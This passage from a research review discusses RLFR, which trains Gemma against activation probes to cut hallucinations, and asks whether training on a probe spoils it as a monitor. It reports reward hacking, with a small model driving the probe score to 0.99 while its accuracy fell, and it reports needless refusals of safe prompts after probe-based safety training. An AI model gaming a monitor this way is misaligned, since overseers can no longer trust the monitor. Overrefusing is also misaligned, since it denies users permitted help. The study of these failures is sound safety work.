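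A correction can also count as "fixed" if it removes a falsehood without showing any new knowledge. In one of the randomly chosen examples, Gemma had illustrated severe blood loss with an invented motorway crash. Its correction replaced the crash with a general statement about causes of blood loss, and Gemini counted this as a fix.

### Side effects and cost

Making fewer claims explains little of the trained model's improvement. Without inserted corrections, its answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. With corrections, the number fell to 59.1. At the original error rate, this drop would account for only about one of the eight unsupported claims removed from the text.

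Gemma's general abilities did not change much either. Its score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on GSM8K, and fell from 23.3 to 23.0 on MATH. The MATH scores are hard to interpret because Google reports 83.8 for the same original model, so the test set-up may have hidden a change. In 999 comparisons of complete answers without corrections, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

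Inserted corrections caused a new kind of failure in about 3% of answers. When asked about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, Gemma began normally, then wrongly retracted its claim that the case existed. It then repeatedly described the case and retracted the description. The reward applied only to separate replies, so Gemma was never trained to continue an answer after a correction.

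The main practical advantage is that the rewards are cheap. Running the probes and the accompanying judge cost $3,818 over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, based on one search for each of 32,768 replies per step at $35 per thousand searches. The comparison assumes that training on Gemini's more accurate verdicts would have taken just as many steps.

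It also leaves out the cost of labelling the data for the probes. At the same price and one search per request, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten costs about $35,000, and grading the replies adds about $23,000. With this $58,000 included, the probes still cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini, but the saving in a single run is much smaller than the 90-fold saving the researchers report. Reusing the probes in further runs would bring the saving closer to 90-fold.

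Gemini supplied the labels and also graded the results, a weakness RLFR shares with BALTO. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, which makes a large error unlikely but doesn't independently measure the 58%.

### Does the model already know?

Goodfire argues for RLFR on the grounds that a model's activations contain information about errors that the model does not use when it writes. The company suggests this may happen because the model does not reliably identify whether a task calls for fact or fiction, because ordinary training rewards confident but made-up answers, or because the parts of the model that check a fact are poorly connected to the parts that state it.

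One comparison supports this. Using the reward probes to choose among 256 replies from the untrained Gemma led to a successful fix or retraction for 34% of caught errors, compared with 22% when Gemma graded the replies in writing on a scale from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades increased its hallucinations. But the comparison is uneven because the probes had learned from more than 600,000 replies graded by Gemini, while the written judge had only a prompt. Some of the probes' advantage may come from having learned from Gemini what good corrections look like.

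In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence. They trained linear probes on seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, using 500 trivia questions, then pushed each model's hidden state along the direction that separated right from wrong answers. This corrected none of the wrong answers at any of the six strengths they tried. In the five larger models, output confidence also detected errors better than the probes did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC was 0.75 for confidence and 0.67 for the probe.

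The weak detection is probably due partly to the set-up, as the probes were trained on far fewer examples than Obeso and colleagues' were, and the answers were short. The failure to correct is more informative, although Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position. A signal that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer. Steering did help in TOPL's test, but there the facts were in the document. RLFR allows for this by letting Gemma retract a claim, and retractions make up most of its successes.

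### Whether training on a probe spoils it

Many researchers object in principle to training on a probe, because developers want to use probes as independent monitors of a model's behaviour. A model trained to score well on a monitor may learn to do so without behaving better, and the monitor would then no longer reveal the problem. This would waste a training run if the probe was meant to detect factual errors, but it could be much more serious if the probe was meant to detect deception or harmful intent.

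Prasad and colleagues tested whether this had happened to their reward probes. They used the probes to choose the best of 32 replies from the trained model, running them once on the original Gemma's activations and once on the trained model's. Across three runs, the replies chosen with the original activations fixed 22.7% of the caught errors and retracted 32.7%. With the trained model's activations, the figures were 22.9% and 32.4%. The monitor, which supplied no reward, caught 62% of hallucinations before training and 61% after.

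These results are good evidence that the probes still worked after this particular training. Since Gemini judged the outcomes, they also show that Gemma got better at making corrections, not just at scoring well on the probes. But training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers say that further optimisation might give a different result.

Later work on harmful requests gives RLFR's design some support. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares a reward read from a frozen model with training directly through the probe. With the frozen reward, the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86, against 0.87 in models trained without any penalty for harm. But models trained with the frozen reward needlessly refused 14% to 20% of a set of safe prompts, compared with 2% to 10% after training through the probe. RLFR had a similar side effect, as Gemma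 learned to change every claim that the monitor flagged, including the true ones.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead keeps retraining the probes as the model changes. With fixed probes, the training loss could fall to zero while the model still complied with harmful requests. Training against updated probes made the model safer and more honest, and new probes trained afterwards could still detect both properties. However, a probe's score doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, and some of the safer models gave empty or disrupted answers instead of a clear refusal.

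### When an accurate probe makes a bad reward

A student project at Stanford shows that such training can go badly. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (June 2026), Yeung and Ramaswamy studied Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. They first trained the model with that check as the reward, then trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The probe's AUC was 0.98.

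Picking the answer with the highest probe score from 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the training reward, in place of the exact check, the model learned to get high scores without solving the puzzles. Over 100 training steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the share of correct answers fell from 30% to 17%.

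A probe's AUC applies only to the text it was measured on. Training rewards the text that the probe scores highest, so it can lead the generator to write text on which the probe is no longer accurate. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe is safer when its score has less direct influence on the generator's updates, and they propose three ways to limit that influence.

| Use of the probe in training | Result |
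|---|---|
| Multiply its score by the exact check, so that a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1 | 61.1% correct, against 58.3% with the exact check alone |
| Train on the four highest-scoring answers out of eight, with the exact check as the reward | 59.8% correct |
| Subtract its average score on the other answers from the exact reward, to reduce noise | Not tested |

Accuracy didn't collapse in the first two designs, though the gains are too small to be statistically reliable. The third design should be safe in theory because the subtraction doesn't change which answers the training favours.

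All three designs keep the exact check, so they offer little help with long factual answers, where the reason to use a probe is that there is no easy check. RLFR worked, although by the students' rule it should be risky, because its probe scores are the main reward and no outside source confirms them during training.

Several differences could explain this. RLFR always reads activations from the same original model, whereas the Stanford project reloaded its reading model from the latest version each round. Gemma is about 24 times as large as the Stanford project's model, and it was rewarded for short replies about particular claims, with further checks on the replies' form. RLFR also gave the KL term more weight. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which a developer could safely drop.

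Both projects would have looked successful judged by the probe's score alone. Only the exact check in one and Gemini's searches in the other showed the actual results. Developers who train on a probe therefore need to verify at least a sample of the answers by other means throughout the run. Prasad and colleagues suggest passing claims to a more expensive verifier when the probe's score is uncertain. But by the end of the Stanford runs, the probe rated answers as almost certainly correct when most were wrong, so the sample should also include claims with confident scores.
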